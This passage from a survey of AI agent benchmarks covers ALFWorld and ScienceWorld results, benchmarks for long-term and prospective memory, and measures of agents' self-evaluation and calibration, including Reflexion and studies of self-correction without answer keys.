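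It also largely ignored whether its actions worked. In the test with silent failures, it immediately repeated a failed action in only 13 of 403 cases, and usually discovered the problem later, when the next action it needed was unavailable. Patrol originally had the same fault and won a third of these games. After Chen and Chen added one rule to repeat any action that gets the reply "Nothing happens", Patrol won all of them.

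These tests cover small, older models. The agents never encountered fake actions or silent failures in training, so they may have failed because the situation was new to them rather than because they ignore what they read. Chen and Chen suggest training an agent on altered games to distinguish between these explanations.

### An egg in the wrong place

Predictable locations make ALFWorld easier, but an agent that relies on common sense can fail when an object is somewhere unexpected. In one game from the tests by Kumar and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can. The egg was in the garbage can from the start, but the agent searched the fridge, countertops, shelves and stove burners, then the cabinets and drawers, until it ran out of steps. A program that rejected impossible actions was assisting the agent, but it didn't help find the egg.

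Kumar and colleagues then let the agent query a second program, which kept a list of the places where the game might put an egg and crossed off those already searched. The agent tried the fridge, the countertop and the microwave, asked which places remained, looked in the garbage can and finished the task.

Across all of ALFWorld, the list of places mainly helped two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B. Sonnet already won nearly all its games and only became slightly faster. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues put most objects in a few of their possible places instead of spreading them evenly. The chores and possible places stayed the same, but the agents without the list did worse. Part of an ordinary ALFWorld score therefore depends on how often objects are where the agent expects them.

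### Experiments in ScienceWorld

ScienceWorld has more room for planning because its world changes without the agent. Wang and colleagues simulated ten connected locations, including a kitchen, a workshop, a greenhouse and the outdoors, with about 200 types of object. Actions such as `pour`, `mix`, `connect` and `wait` make roughly 200,000 combinations with the objects, though few of them are useful at any one time. Several simple simulations run in the background:

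- **Heat** passes between objects in the same container, faster through metal than through ceramic. Substances melt, boil or catch fire at roughly realistic temperatures.
- **Circuits** connect batteries, wires, bulbs and motors in a single loop.
- **Living things** grow from seed to adult if they have what they need, and die if they don't. Some plants inherit traits from both parents.
- **Chemistry and friction** cover mixing substances and sliding blocks down a slope.

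ScienceWorld's 30 tasks cover ten topics. Each task has between 10 and 1,400 variations, which change the substance, the starting room or the contents of the house. Some substances, plants and animals appear only in the test set. In some variations of the boiling and melting tasks the stove doesn't work, so an agent that has learned to use the stove has to find another way to heat the substance, such as building a campfire. None of ALFWorld's six chores requires an agent to change its method like this.

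A ScienceWorld task has a few required goals and between 2 and 15 optional subgoals, such as turning on the stove or raising the temperature by ten degrees. Completing each one adds to a score between 0 and 1. An average score of 0.5 could mean that an agent finished half of its tasks, or that it got halfway through all of them.

### Testing whether something conducts electricity

In the metal fork task, the agent must first "focus" on the fork to mark it as the object being tested. It then connects the battery, wires, fork and bulb in a loop, so current can reach the bulb only through the fork. If the bulb lights, the fork conducts. The score passes 0.5 and 0.7 before the agent puts the fork in one of the two answer boxes.

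A bulb that stays off is harder to interpret, since the object may be an insulator or the agent may have wired the circuit badly. A careful experimenter would replace the object with a wire and see whether the bulb lights. The task does not require this check. An agent that skips the experiment and guesses between the two boxes will be right about half the time.

Most language models can state that metal conducts electricity without testing it, so Wang and colleagues included a second version of the task with an invented material, such as "unknown substance B", whose properties the game sets at random. The agent has to run the experiment to find the answer. An agent that does much better with known materials than with unknown ones is probably relying on recall. Three other topics have similar pairs of tasks.

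In 2022 the comparison did not work as intended. These are the average scores of the best agent:

| Topic | Known material or plant | Unknown material or plant |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature at which a substance changes state | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Electrical conductivity | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Friction | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Inherited traits | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The agents had so much trouble navigating and handling objects that they rarely got far enough for scientific knowledge to matter. The pairs should be more useful with today's models, which do get that far, but an average over all 30 tasks hides the difference.

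### A small agent against large models

Wang and colleagues' best agent, DRRN, averaged 0.17 over the 30 tasks with only 1.5 million parameters. Two language models, each with 11 billion parameters, both averaged 0.08. DRRN had learned by trial and error in the game, whereas the language models had learned from more than 200,000 steps recorded from an expert program. Wang and colleagues concluded that practice in an environment can matter more than model size.

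A follow-up by Wang and colleagues weakens this conclusion. They trained 770-million-parameter versions of the language models on the same kind of recordings. These scored between 0.13 and 0.17, and the best equalled DRRN. Something other than learning from recordings must therefore have held back the 11-billion-parameter models, and they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings.

All of these agents also depended on a list of valid actions. DRRN picked its actions from the list. The large models wrote their own commands, but so many were invalid that the models scored zero until Wang and colleagues restricted them to the list. Even with the list, DRRN scored only 0.56 on the easiest task, which is to find a non-living thing and put it in a box, while choosing valid actions at random scored 0.63.

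### What the strongest models still get wrong

By 2026 a general-purpose model could do most of these experiments. Kumar and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.6 on 24 of the 30 task types and found that it "mostly saturates" ScienceWorld, as it does ALFWorld. Stronger models have appeared since. The layout of the house never changes, which makes ScienceWorld easier, and Kumar and colleagues observed that the objects needed for a task vary less in location than in ALFWorld.

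They counted partial credit, however, and stricter rules could leave more room for improvement. *LifeMem* counts a ScienceWorld task as a success only if the agent earns the full score within 35 steps, about a third of the original limit. The original benchmark also has an easy mode, in which agents can teleport between rooms and flowerpots are self-watering. A ScienceWorld score should be reported with the scoring rule, the step limit and whether easy mode was on.

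In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent models a mixture of planning tasks, including some from ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. There were two ScienceWorld experiments that no model completed. This may be partly because an agent had only eight rounds of decisions, though it could take several actions in each.

In one task, the agent had to find an animal and move it to a container. A DeepSeek model spent three of its eight rounds inspecting its surroundings and ran out of rounds with 89 steps unused. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly treated a blue jay's egg as an animal and finished the task.

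Household chores were harder when the agents had to work from images. On 40 tasks from ALFRED and ALFWorld, OpenAI's Astra completed 29 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 30, while the three open-weight models each completed between 4 and 8. With only 40 tasks, the two leading scores could be off by about 14 percentage points in either direction, but both are clearly below the 95% or more that much smaller models score in the text games.

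One of these chores was to wash a bar of soap and leave it in the bath. The DeepSeek model washed the soap and put it in an object called "Bathtub", but the task required "BathtubBasin", the inner part of the same bath, and it met only one of three goal conditions. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake, then moved the soap to the basin. The distinction is a quirk of the simulator, and most people would have accepted the soap in either place. But Gemini detected that its first attempt had failed and changed its plan, which Patrol can't do and the text version of ALFWorld seldom requires.

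## Memory that lasts beyond one task

An agent that has just heated an egg in ALFWorld starts the next game with an empty context. If the new task is to heat a mug, it has to work out the steps again. How much this limits an agent depends on what it needs to remember, and researchers use "memory" to mean several different things.

### Five things called memory

Take an assistant that does a household's shopping for several months.

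- It can read the text in its current context: the request, the pages it has opened and the buttons it has clicked.
- Within one episode, it has to remember the price of one kettle while looking at another. In a short episode the price is still in the context, but in a long one the software around the model may have to drop or summarise older pages.
- It may need a fact from an earlier session, such as a nut allergy that someone mentioned in March.
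- It can learn skills from past attempts, for example that a certain shop's search engine handles "66 x 66" better than "66 inches in width".
- It may have to remember to do something later, such as reordering a water filter in June. Psychologists call this prospective memory.

The allergy, the search trick and the filter all require long-term memory, because the assistant has to carry something from one session into another. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses "working memory" for what an agent keeps track of within a task, "factual memory" for information such as the allergy, and "experiential memory" for lessons such as the search trick. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* takes more of its terms from psychology, using "episodic memory" for particular events, "semantic memory" for facts and "procedural memory" for skills.

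A plain agent chooses its next action from π(aₜ | cₜ), where the context cₜ covers only the current episode. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*, add a store M that outlasts the episode. In slightly simplified notation, it works like this:

1. The software looks up entries that seem relevant to the task: mₜ = Retrieve(M, task, cₜ).
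2. The agent chooses an action with those entries in view: π(aₜ | cₜ, mₜ).
3. When the episode ends, the software adds what happened: M ← Update(M, trajectory).

Each step can go wrong. The allergy may never have been saved to memory, the search may miss it, or the model may read it and still order the peanut butter.

The simplest way to give a model long-term memory is to paste the full text of every earlier session into its context. This can work until the text no longer fits or the model loses track of details in it.

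### Do the six benchmarks require long-term memory?

The argument that the benchmarks don't measure long-term memory rests on three claims: each episode starts fresh, the instruction contains the facts specific to its task, and no task depends on an earlier one. If all three are true, an agent without long-term memory can get a perfect score, so a perfect score isn't evidence of long-term memory. Patrol, the program that won all 134 ALFWorld test games, carries no information from one test game to the next.

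Each episode starts afresh under the usual test procedure, but researchers can change this by saving what the agent did. A model's weights also retain a great deal from training. An agent trained on thousands of ALFWorld games has, in a sense, learned from earlier episodes, though it normally learns nothing more during the test.

Instructions in these benchmarks can omit information the agent needs, but the agent can find it during the episode or may know it from training. ALFWorld instructions don't specify where the egg is, ScienceWorld instructions don't specify whether "unknown substance B" conducts electricity, and a HotpotQA bridge question doesn't name the bridge entity. WebShop and Mind2Web instructions are meant to be complete, so they exclude requests like "the same shampoo as last time", which an agent could not carry out without a record of the earlier purchase.

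The 134 ALFWorld games are also independent of one another. If someone shuffled them or deleted half, each remaining game would still be solvable. He and colleagues likewise classify WebShop and Mind2Web as collections of independent, single-session tasks.

The "long-term memory" that Yao and colleagues list among WebShop's challenges only has to last for one purchase. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* counts ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop as indirect tests of memory because an agent has to keep track of earlier observations and intermediate goals, but this too happens within a single episode. The survey also places HotpotQA among the benchmarks designed for memory, as a test of answering questions from a long context, although its ten paragraphs no longer count as long.

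*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* offers a useful way to settle such cases with dependency distance, the gap between an agent receiving a piece of information and needing it. That gap can be within one turn, across turns or across sessions. All six benchmarks test dependencies across turns, but none tests them across sessions.

### When tasks resemble one another

A task that doesn't depend on earlier ones may still be easier for an agent that remembers them. ALFWorld repeats six types of chore, and ScienceWorld's house always has the same layout. An agent that stores its past attempts can reuse what worked.

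*Memory as a Controlled Process* (Jiang et al.) tests how much this helps. Its system, MemCon, is a small program between the agent and a store of past attempts. MemCon can retrieve a few entries or many, search again with a different query when the agent is stuck, merge or delete entries, or do nothing. It can also insert a plan, which it makes by taking the actions from a successful task and replacing particular names with general ones ("shelf 3" becomes "[shelf]"). It saves the plan for tasks of the same type.

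MemCon learns which option to choose by trial and error. For each kind of situation φ and option *a*, it keeps an estimate Q(φ, a) of how well that option has worked, and it picks the option with the highest value of

Q(φ, a) + c√(ln N / Nₐ)

Here N is the number of decisions made so far in that kind of situation, Nₐ is how many times MemCon chose option *a*, and *c* sets how much MemCon experiments. The second term is large for options MemCon has rarely tried, which keeps it from settling too early on one that happened to work. After each task, MemCon raises its estimates for the options it used if the agent succeeded, with a bonus for finishing quickly, and lowers them if the agent failed.

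These scores are for GPT-4.1-mini, averaged over the study's three software frameworks. MemCon controls the G-Memory store, which on its own retrieves entries by fixed rules.

| Benchmark | No memory | G-Memory | G-Memory with MemCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 games | 37.6% | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| ScienceWorld, 100 tasks | 31.0% | 33.3% | 38.7% |
| TriviaQA, 200 questions | 68.7% | 67.2% | 69.8% |

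Memory helped most on ALFWorld, which has six types of chore, and hardly at all on TriviaQA, where knowing the answer to one question seldom helps with the next. This fits the idea that stored experience is useful when tasks are similar.

Most of the ALFWorld gain came from having any memory store. With MemCon's adaptive control, agents solved 11 more games in one framework, about one more in another and no more in the third. These are single runs, so even the 11-game difference could be luck, but the advantage over having no memory is far too large to be explained that way.

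A badly chosen memory can also lower performance. In one framework, Claude Sonnet 4 won 14.2% of ALFWorld games without memory and 31.3% with G-Memory, but only 6.7% with a simpler store that retrieved similar past attempts. The low score without memory and the drop with the simpler store both suggest that the model struggled with the test's format, and long transcripts of other games may have made this worse.

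On ALFWorld, the agent mostly gains know-how. A saved plan for heating and placing an object is close to the scripts that Patrol's programmers wrote by hand, except that the agent derives it from its own successes. This is a form of learning, but facts about the mug in game 40 don't matter in game 41. The agent also learns from the game whether each attempt succeeded, which it often couldn't do in real use. Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes notes on its failures before trying again, relies on a similar signal. Because the memory store starts empty, the score is an average over a period of learning and may depend on the order of the tasks.

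The six benchmarks test whether an agent keeps track of things within an episode. If the agent has a memory store, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld can also measure how well it reuses skills, although neither requires it to. None of the six benchmarks tests whether an agent remembers a fact from an earlier session that a later task needs but doesn't repeat, or whether it carries out an errand left over from an earlier episode.

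### Recalling past conversations

LoCoMo and LongMemEval, both from 2024, test whether a system can answer questions about earlier conversations. For example, if a user mentions living in Leeds and later talks about moving to York, the system might have to say where the user lives now.

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) reports that LoCoMo has 7,512 questions but that its conversations are only about 9,000 tokens long. Current models can read such a conversation all at once, which makes LoCoMo closer to a reading test than a memory test. LongMemEval has 500 questions about chat histories of 115,000 tokens in one version and 1.5 million in another. The questions test skills such as combining information from several sessions, following changes over time and recognising that the user never mentioned something. Hu and colleagues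 object that its synthetic conversations cover few topics and are not very realistic.

LongMemEval scores retrieval separately from the answer. One of its measures is Recall@K, the share of relevant entries that appear among the first K results. If the answer requires two old messages and only one is in the top five, Recall@5 is 0.5. Low recall shows that a system has trouble finding relevant entries, while wrong answers despite high recall show that it has trouble using them.

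For their own benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, Hu, Wang and McAuley split long texts into chunks and feed them to the agent in order. The texts run from 103,000 to 1.44 million tokens, and 2,071 questions test four competencies:

- **Accurate retrieval** means finding the right passage. In one task, the agent reads a novel and then picks the event that comes next after up to five earlier ones.
- **Test-time learning** means picking up a new skill from examples. The agent sees labelled banking queries, for example, and then has to sort new ones into the same 77 categories.
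- **Long-range understanding** means drawing on a whole text, as in summarising a novel or solving the case in a detective story.
- **Selective forgetting** means replacing old information with new. The agent reads a true fact and later a false one that contradicts it, with instructions to trust the later version.

"Forgetting" is a slightly misleading name for the last of these, since the agent can keep the old fact as long as it answers with the new one. Questions that combine several facts, such as where a certain person's spouse died, are harder. No system that Hu and colleagues tested did well on all four competencies.

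In all of these tests, the agent can tell from the question that something in the past matters. A shopping assistant has to remember a household member's allergy before it orders peanut butter, without anyone asking about allergies.

### Learning from a sequence of tasks

*LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents improve with practice. An agent works through tasks in a fixed order: 500 with a database, 500 with a Linux operating system and 396 with a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts). The tasks share skills, such as sorting a table or changing who may open a file.

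Zheng and colleagues measure how closely two tasks are related by taking the share of each task's skills that the other also needs, then computing the harmonic mean of the two shares, as in F1. If one task needs four skills and another needs only two of those four, the shares are 0.5 and 1, and the relatedness is 0.67.

LifelongAgentBench describes its tasks as interdependent, but they depend on one another only through the skills they share. The software deletes the database table after each task and replaces the operating system with a fresh copy, so an agent never needs to know what it did to a file ten tasks ago. The benchmark is therefore a more systematic version of what Jiang and colleagues did with ALFWorld.

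The main experiment puts an agent's most recent successful attempts into its context. These are some of the success rates on the database tasks:

| Model | No past attempts | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 19% | 73% | 75% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 81% | 86% | 88% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 82% | 71% | 72% | Out of memory |

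The smaller Llama model improved greatly, but nearly all of the gain came from the first four examples. A Qwen model of similar size scored 74% with no examples, so the examples may have helped the Llama model mainly by showing what a valid answer looked like. The larger Qwen model did worse with examples than without.

More experience did not always help the smaller Llama model either. On the operating-system tasks, its success rate rose from 43% to 50% with 4 or 16 past attempts and fell back to 42% with 32. Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to irrelevant material and the length of the input. Splitting 16 attempts into small groups, having the model answer once with each group and taking a vote raised its database score from 61% to 75%. However, their main results also show 75% for 16 attempts without voting, so scores seem to vary considerably between experiments.

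### A purchase that depends on an earlier one

MemoryArena, a benchmark by He and colleagues, has tasks in which the agent needs a particular fact from an earlier session. Its 701 tasks average about seven sessions each. The agent buys sets of matching products, plans group trips, searches the web for something that meets a growing list of conditions, or works through a proof in mathematics or physics.

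The shopping tasks use WebShop's catalogue. In each of six sessions, the agent chooses one of five products: the correct one, two that are compatible with earlier purchases but worse on some measure, such as price or rating, and two that are incompatible. In one task, the first three sessions go like this:

1. The agent buys an LED television.
2. It buys a compact Sony soundbar.
3. It has to buy a wall mount for the television. According to the instruction, a compact soundbar goes with an articulating mount (one with a movable arm) and must not be combined with a low-profile one. A soundbar with Dolby Atmos goes with a low-profile mount. The instruction doesn't repeat which soundbar the agent bought.

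GPT-5-mini got this right when its context contained the full history. It noted that the soundbar was compact, searched for an articulating mount and bought one. The same model failed when it searched a memory store using BM25, the word-matching formula behind WebShop's search engine. The search returned the compatibility rules and some product options, but not the record of the soundbar. The model noted that it could not identify the soundbar it had bought, and chose a low-profile mount because it fitted the television.

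The search probably failed because a request for a wall mount shares few words with a record of buying a soundbar. To find that record, the agent would have had to read the rules, realise that the soundbar mattered and then search for it. In the experiments, however, the software searched the memory store only once, at the start of each session.

The rule is odd, since a small soundbar has no obvious need for a movable mount. This makes the task less realistic, but it also means the agent can't get the right answer by common sense.

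Few agents finished a whole set. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its full history in context, made 79% of the purchases correctly but completed only 12% of the sets. If each of the six purchases in a set independently had a 79% chance of being correct, it would have completed about 24% of the sets (0.79⁶). One explanation is that some purchases are much harder than others, and He and colleagues found that success generally fell in later sessions.

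### Does good recall lead to good use?

He and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because agents that come close to a perfect score on tests like LoCoMo do poorly on MemoryArena. For example, MemGPT, Mem0 and MIRIX are memory systems that their developers evaluated on LoCoMo. When combined with GPT-5-mini, none of them completed a single set of products on MemoryArena.

This comparison is limited evidence about whether recall predicts use, because MemoryArena is much harder than LoCoMo in ways unrelated to memory. A system could score high on LoCoMo and low on MemoryArena even if both tests ranked systems in the same order. To find out whether systems that recall information better also use it better, researchers would need to run the same systems on both tests and compare the rankings. The main results for MemoryArena don't include LoCoMo scores.

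Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence. He and colleagues supplied the agent with the correct results of all earlier sessions, along with short notes on how to do the task. This removes most of the need for recall:

| Type of task | Success with the agent's own history | Success with correct results supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 1% | 2.6% |
| Group travel | 0% | 5% |
| Web search | 6% | 11% |
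| Mathematics | 26% | 42% |

Near-perfect memory helped everywhere, but the agent still failed most of the time, so recall alone is not enough. A low MemoryArena score is therefore poor evidence of bad memory. In one shopping task, GPT-5-mini bought the first suitable moisturiser it opened, although it had been told to prefer the lowest price and a cheaper one was on the list. An agent with a perfect record of its earlier purchases could make the same mistake.

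The travel tasks show the difference between recall and use more precisely. Each traveller adds wishes that may refer to someone else's plans, which may in turn refer to a third person's. An agent met only 48% of the wishes at the start of such a chain, 29% of those one step along and 15% of those four steps along. It had the full history in its context, so the decline must come from difficulty finding and connecting the right details.

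Having the text in context doesn't guarantee recall either. In one trip, a traveller, Jasmine, wants a breakfast priced within 10% of Rebecca's lunch on the third day, at a higher-rated restaurant. MemGPT's summary of about 3,000 characters included that lunch's $48 price, and the agent found a breakfast for $45. An agent with the full history of some 20,000 characters chose one for $19.

The best kind of memory store depends on the task. In shopping, GPT-5-mini got 58% of purchases right with its full history and between 27% and 50% with the five specialised memory systems. In web search, where a single session can exceed 120,000 tokens, it completed 6% of tasks with the full history and 28% with BM25 retrieval. A summary can omit a detail that a later purchase depends on, but the same detail can be hard to find in a complete history.

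All of these models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026. He et al. also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, which met 89% of the travellers' wishes but didn't plan a single trip successfully, because a trip counts as a success only if every detail of every traveller's plan is right.

### Remembering to do something later

An agent can also know what to do but fail to do it at the right time. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests this with a text version of Virtual Week, a board game that psychologists use to study prospective memory. The agent goes through seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step, it reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, chooses how to continue the day, and decides whether any of its errands are due.

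Some errands depend on the time ("Take asthma medication at 21:00") and others on an event ("Book the appointment when a slot opens in the portal"). The agent sees the clock, its email and nine other sources only if it checks them. There are 81 scored errands and 74 decoys, and some errands change or are cancelled during the week.

The score is F1, calculated over errands instead of words. Suppose an agent completes 60 of the 81 errands on time and also does 20 things that were not due. Its precision is 60/80, its recall is 60/81 and its F1 is 0.75. An agent that did everything at every step would have perfect recall but very low precision.

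Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in several set-ups. F1 in this table is the average over the models, and the other figures are totals:

| Set-up | F1 | Actions that were not due | Checks of the clock, email and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 60.0% | 199 | 106 |
| Agent keeps a list of pending errands | 62.8% | 134 | 118 |
| Agent can turn on regular reminders to check | 65.1% | 178 | 130 |
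| Automatic reminder every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 203 |
| Coordinator with three subagents | 45.2% | 273 | 1,661 |

The 65.1% that the abstract gives as a GPT-5.4 agent's score is the average across models for the best set-up. GPT-5.4 reached 79.1%. The lead of the optional reminders also depends heavily on one small model, Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from 42.0% to 71.9%. Without that model, the list of errands has the highest average, 65.0% compared with 64.1%. All the runs use the same simulated week, so small differences between set-ups may not hold for another week.

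Automatic reminders led the agents to carry out more of the errands that depended on checking something, but also to do many things that weren't due.

The hardest errands depended on a source other than the clock, such as a new email. Agents with optional reminders carried out only 10% of these. One reason is that they checked only about once every five steps. Yet the coordinator and its subagents checked more than twelve times as often and carried out just 5%.

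## An agent's judgement of its own work

A shopping assistant that has lost its record of a nut allergy can still avoid harm if it recognises that its allergy information is missing and tells the household. This requires self-evaluation, an agent's judgement of its own work.

Suppose two agents each complete 60 of 100 tasks. The first flags 40 results as doubtful, including 35 of its 40 failures and 5 of its successes. It hands over the other 60 as finished, and 55 of those (92%) are right. The second flags nothing and hands over all 100 results as finished. A user of the first agent has to check 40 results but can mostly rely on the rest, while a user of the second has to check all 100 or accept that 40 are wrong. The six benchmarks would rank the agents equal because both have a 60% success rate.

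### Four abilities

An agent can be good at one part of self-evaluation and bad at another:

- **Knowing whether it can answer.** Before it starts, the agent estimates whether it knows a fact or can do a task.
- **Noticing a wrong step.** An ALFWorld agent reads "Nothing happens" and realises that it is not holding the mug.
- **Judging a finished task.** A WebShop agent checks the size and colour before it buys.
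- **Acting on the judgement.** The agent tries again, declines to answer, reports that it failed or asks the person.

Success rates measure some of this indirectly, because an agent that notices a mistake in time may be able to fix it, but recognising a failure it can't fix doesn't raise its score. In ALFWorld, the agent doesn't need to judge whether it has finished, because the game signals when the task is complete. In TriviaQA and HotpotQA, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

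### Measuring confidence

To measure self-evaluation, researchers usually ask a model how likely it is to succeed at a task, then compare its estimate with the result. *Blind Spots* (2026) uses this method for tasks in a computer terminal, averaging five estimates that the model gives after reading only the instruction.

Suppose agents A and B each complete 6 of 10 tasks. A is 90% confident about five tasks, of which it completes four, and 60% confident about the other five, of which it completes two. B is 60% confident about all ten. Four common measures compare them:

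- **Calibration error** is the average gap between confidence and success, calculated over groups of tasks with similar confidence. A's gaps are 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which average 0.15. B's error is 0.
- **The Brier score** is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. A scores (4 × 0.1² + 0.9² + 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.225, and B scores (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24.
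- **Accuracy at a given coverage** is the share of correct results among those the agent is most confident about. At 50% coverage, A's accuracy is 4/5 = 80%. B has no favourites, so any five of its results would be 60% right on average.
- **AUROC** is the chance that a random success has a higher confidence than a random failure, with ties counting as half. A scores 0.71, and B scores 0.5, which is no better than chance.

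B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. A is more useful, even though it is overconfident. A low calibration error therefore means little without one of the measures of whether an agent can tell its successes from its failures.

### Declining to answer

Joshi and colleagues did not test whether a system can judge when to decline a TriviaQA question, and left that to future work. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) later used trivia questions without documents to study whether models know what they know, with TriviaQA as one of its main sources. It introduced P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability "that I know" the answer. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as showing that language models can predict which questions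 they will answer correctly.

AA-Omniscience is a newer test of factual knowledge whose net score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*). The score runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means a model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. If a wrong answer lowers the score as much as a right one raises it, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure.

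The firm also reports a "hallucination rate":

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

This rate is the share of questions that a model answered wrongly, out of all the questions it did not get right. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero, so readers need to consider accuracy as well.

In autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, which implies that it answered 22% of the questions wrongly. About a quarter of the answers Fable gave were wrong, compared with about 7% of Carbon's, but a test of accuracy alone would rank Fable first. The two models differ in much the same way as the two agents with a success rate of 60%.

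Models have improved since the test began. When *AA-Omniscience* (2025) came out, only three leading models had a net score above zero, and GPT-5, which shared the highest accuracy (39%), had a hallucination rate of 81%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are not directly comparable with those for Carbon and Fable 5.1, because in October the firm removed questions that had become too easy. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, which does not penalise wrong guesses.

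An agent with a search tool can look up an answer, which is better than refusing to give one, but it still has to recognise when it needs to search.

### How Reflexion works

Reflexion is a method for acting on failure by trying again. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, combined an actor, an evaluator and a self-reflection model in a loop:

1. The actor, such as a ReAct agent, attempts the task and produces a trajectory τₜ.
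2. The evaluator Mₑ scores it: rₜ = Mₑ(τₜ).
3. If the attempt failed, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier notes, and writes a new note about what went wrong.
4. The software saves the note, keeping at most three, and resets the task. The actor tries again with the notes in its context.

The model's weights stay the same throughout, so the agent learns only through the notes.

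In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1 and took the mug, but then went to desk 2 and tried and failed to use the lamp from there. In its note, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt, it went to desk 1, took the mug, turned on the lamp and won. Its diagnosis was wrong, since it took the mug first again and still succeeded. The note probably helped by reminding the agent where the lamp was.

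Using GPT-3, the agent won 130 of the 134 ALFWorld games (97%) within 12 trials, 22 percentage points more than an agent that retried without notes. A game counted as won if any trial succeeded, so this score is not comparable with scores from a single attempt.

On 100 HotpotQA questions, GPT-4 with the Wikipedia tool improved from 39% to 51% when it retried with notes. Given the supporting text instead, it improved from 68% to 80%. Agents that retried without notes solved none of the questions they had failed the first time. In another comparison, the notes added 8 points beyond the benefit of seeing the previous attempt. The notes therefore seem to have helped, at least once the agent knew that it had failed.

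That knowledge mostly came from outside the agent:

| Task | What triggered another try | What confirmed success |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | A hand-written rule: more than 30 actions, or the same action and reply more than three times in a row | The game |
| HotpotQA | No exact match with the answer key | The answer key |
| Programming | Failure on tests that the agent wrote | The agent's own tests, then the benchmark's tests for the final score |

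Shinn and colleagues also tried a language model as the evaluator in ALFWorld, but the result of 130 games comes from the hand-written rule.

Only the programming agent had to judge its work without such help. Its score rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, but fell from 80% to 77% on MBPP, another set. The quality of the agent's own tests explains much of the difference. Among programs that passed those tests, about 1% were wrong on HumanEval and 16% on MBPP.

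On 50 hard Rust programming problems, GPT-4 solved 30 by itself and 34 with Reflexion. When Shinn and colleagues removed the tests but kept the notes, it solved 26, because it kept editing programs that were already correct. A difference of four problems could be luck, but the drop without tests is consistent with later criticism of the method.

### Is a retry with an answer key self-evaluation?

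Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argue that it isn't. If an answer key decides when to stop, the agent never has to judge its own answer, and someone who already has the key has little need for the agent. They repeated earlier experiments with the key and without it. In the version without, the model reviewed its answer, wrote feedback and answered again, for up to two rounds:

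| Test and model | First answer | With the key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-4 | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Grade-school maths, GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| Common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |

The gains disappeared without the answer key. The HotpotQA results cover only 100 questions, which Huang and colleagues considered too few for a closer analysis. The maths results cover 1,319 questions.

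A little algebra shows how much the key helps. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *c* the chance that a review fixes a wrong answer and *d* the chance that it spoils a right one. The accuracy after a review is:

- with the key: a + (1 − a)c
- without the key: a + (1 − a)c − ad

When an answer key limits the review to wrong answers, the score can't fall, because the agent never reconsiders a right one. Without the key, reviewing raises the score only if the agent fixes more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. The more accurate a model already is, the more reliable its judgement has to be for a review to help. GPT-4 got 95.5% of the maths problems right at first, so if it spoiled 1% of its right answers, it would have to fix 21% of its wrong ones to keep the same score. Its score fell to 89.0% after two rounds of review.

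The common-sense questions are multiple choice with five options, which makes the answer key even more helpful. A model that guessed at random among the remaining options after each wrong answer would fix half of its errors in two tries without understanding them. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it achieved.

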